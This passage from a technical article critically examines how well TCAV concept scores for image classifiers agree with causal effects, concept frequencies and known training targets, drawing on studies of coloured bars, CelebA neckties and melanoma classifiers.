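| red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| red bar | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
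| pasted object | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| blonde hair | 98% / 2% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| blonde hair | 95% / 5% | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. This is a fair warning against reading the score as an amount, but the two columns have different units. The causal effect is a change in probability, whereas the TCAV score is the share of images with a positive directional derivative and has a neutral value of about one half. A concept can therefore have a causal effect that rounds to 0.00 and a correct TCAV score of 1. It would be fairer to compare the score with the share of the same image pairs in which the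 logit rises, because both are on the same scale.

TCAV looks better at ranking the networks, since within each group its score orders them almost exactly as the causal effect does. The same holds for seven networks trained on coloured digits. As the link between colour and digit weakened, the average effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and Goyal and colleagues' TCAV measure fell from 0.160 to 0.117. But the plain difference also gets the order almost exactly right, and it is calculated without looking inside the network. The ranking is an easy test because all these numbers tend to rise with the bias in the training data.

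A harder test would compare networks whose reliance on a concept does not simply follow the bias in their data. The two experiments with bars contain one such comparison, and the TCAV scores rank the two networks in the wrong order. The network that ignored colour despite the 90% bias scored 1.0, while the network with the 99% / 50% split, which did use colour, scored 0.96.

Causal effects are difficult to measure in ordinary photographs because nobody can remove a bicycle, for example, without changing anything else. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to produce the pairs of images. When the model generated both images in a pair, the estimated effects of the bars and the pasted objects were within 0.07 of the true effects. When it generated only a counterpart to a real image, one estimate was 0.35 when the true effect was 0.69. Estimated effects therefore also need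 checking before TCAV scores are judged against them.

### Is frequency a fair target?

Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, compare TCAV scores with how often people marked a concept as present in each class. Their method drops the assumption that a concept corresponds to one direction. Suppose a layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, and the two groups have the same mean. A classifier with a curved boundary can still separate them. The concept's side of this boundary is the concept activation region, and the TCAR score is the fraction of a class's examples that fall inside it.

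Both scores were computed at the penultimate layer of three networks and correlated with the true frequencies across all class-concept pairs.

| Data | Concepts | Correlation of TCAV with frequency | Correlation of TCAR with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 4, such as loops and curves | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| heartbeats | 4 types of abnormal beat | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| birds | 112, such as wing colours | 0.52 | 0.86 |

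Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as evidence that TCAR describes the link between classes and concepts more faithfully. It does if that link means how often they occur together. A TCAR score counts the examples in which a classifier detects the concept, so a perfect classifier would give a correlation of exactly 1. The calculation never uses the logits, so replacing the network's last step with random weights would ruin its predictions but leave every TCAR score unchanged.

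TCAV measures how the output responds to a step toward a concept, so the concept's frequency is not a fair target for TCAV scores. The heartbeat network has two classes, normal and abnormal, and Crabbé and van der Schaar use the gradient of the class's probability. With two classes and one linear step, that gradient has the same direction for every example, so each TCAV score must be 0 or 1. Suppose all the scores are correct, and each of the four abnormal types scores 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class. If the types make up 10%, 40%, 5% and 45% of the abnormal beats, the correlation between scores and frequencies is 0.71. These shares are invented, but they show that a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with scores that are all correct.

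Some of the individual disagreements may also be legitimate. TCAV gave a low score for curves in the digit 2, although a 2 normally has a curve. More curvature might make a 2 look more like a 3 or an 8, which would lower the model's probability for 2. The high score for yellow wings in the class "American crow" is harder to defend. It may come from a poor CAV, since the linear classifiers were considerably less accurate than the curved ones in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar's accuracy results are therefore more worrying for TCAV than the correlations, but only edited pictures of crows could show whether this score is wrong.

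### Neckties and blond hair

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, about 99.35% of the people with blond hair wear no necktie. A network that learns to recognise blond hair might use a necktie as evidence against it, so Aslam and colleagues expect a low TCAV score for "necktie" in the blond class. They computed the CAVs by comparing photographs of people with and without neckties.

Aslam and colleagues report scores for the other class, people without blond hair, where a high score would fit the same expectation. With SignalCAV, the score was 1.000 at all five layers tested in each of three networks. With support vector machines, most scores were above 0.85, but three were close to 0.5 and not significant. They conclude that both methods found the right direction and that SignalCAV's results can be trusted.

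That conclusion is too strong, because the test does not independently measure what the networks use. The network may have learned to look only at hair, in which case a score of 1 would be an error or reflect a negligible effect. The 99.35% is also hard to interpret without the share of people in the other class who wear no necktie. If that share were also about 99%, neckties would be almost no help in telling the classes apart.

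Most people who wear neckties are men, so the CAV may point partly towards male faces. If blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, a step towards "male" would produce the expected scores even if the network ignored neckties. Even without these problems, the test checks only the sign of each effect, and three random directions, one for each network, would all give the expected sign one time in eight. A much better test would be to add neckties to photographs and remove them, as Goyal and colleagues did with hair colour.

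### Networks trained to detect one concept

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* takes a more direct approach, training 16 classifiers to each detect one of four features that doctors look for in skin lesions, then checking whether TCAV could identify which one. A separate network had estimated seven such features in every image. To keep the other six from revealing the target feature's value, the study paired images with high and low values of the target but similar values of the rest.

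TCAV passed for a classifier if, in at least 6 of 8 settings, the target had the highest average score of the seven features and differed significantly from random CAVs. The settings combined two layers, two sources of concept examples and two sets of class images. TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. If the settings were independent and the ranking random, a given classifier would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of passing. The settings are not independent, because they share a network and many images, but 11 passes are still far more than chance would produce.

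TCAV passed for 11 of the 12 classifiers based on ResNet-50 but for none of the four vision transformers. The test covered only four transformers and two layers in each, so it does not show that TCAV fails on transformers in general, but an analyst should not assume from the ResNet-50 results that it works on them.

Captum's version of TCAV did not pass for any of the three classifiers the study tried it on. This is weak evidence about TCAV as a method, because the study ran Captum only on last layers, where many features tie.

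The study also tested a method that changes the images, using a generative model that produces skin lesion images from values for the seven features. It raised one feature at a time from 0 to 1 and recorded the change in the classifier's logit. This method identified the target for all 16 classifiers. The comparison with TCAV somewhat favours it, because the same network had labelled the images for both the generator and the classifiers. With labels from a second network, the method still identified the target for all 12 classifiers tested, but the study did not run TCAV on them.

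The generated changes also affected more than the intended feature. Raising "pigmentation" increased the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and another feature, the blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. The resulting change in the logit therefore can't be treated as the true effect of pigmentation, because it includes the effect of the veil.

An earlier attempt in the same study shows that a known training label can be a poor guide to what a classifier uses. One classifier had learned to separate images with the highest and lowest estimates of blue-whitish veil, without any matching. Nearly all the estimates were close to zero, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV ranked the veil first, which counted as a pass because it matched the label. But its concept examples for the veil came from the same estimates, so they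 probably differed in vascular structures too. Changing the images instead raised the logit by 4.9 for vascular structures, 4.9 for pigmentation and only 1.2 for the veil. The classifier had therefore probably learned mostly about vascular structures and pigmentation, even though the label alone would favor TCAV's result over the other method's.

A benchmark also needs networks with nothing to find. The study trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels and applied the image-changing method to them. Under its rule for identifying a target, four of them would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment network, another of the seven features. The study ran TCAV on only one of the 18, so how often TCAV would produce similar false positives is unknown.
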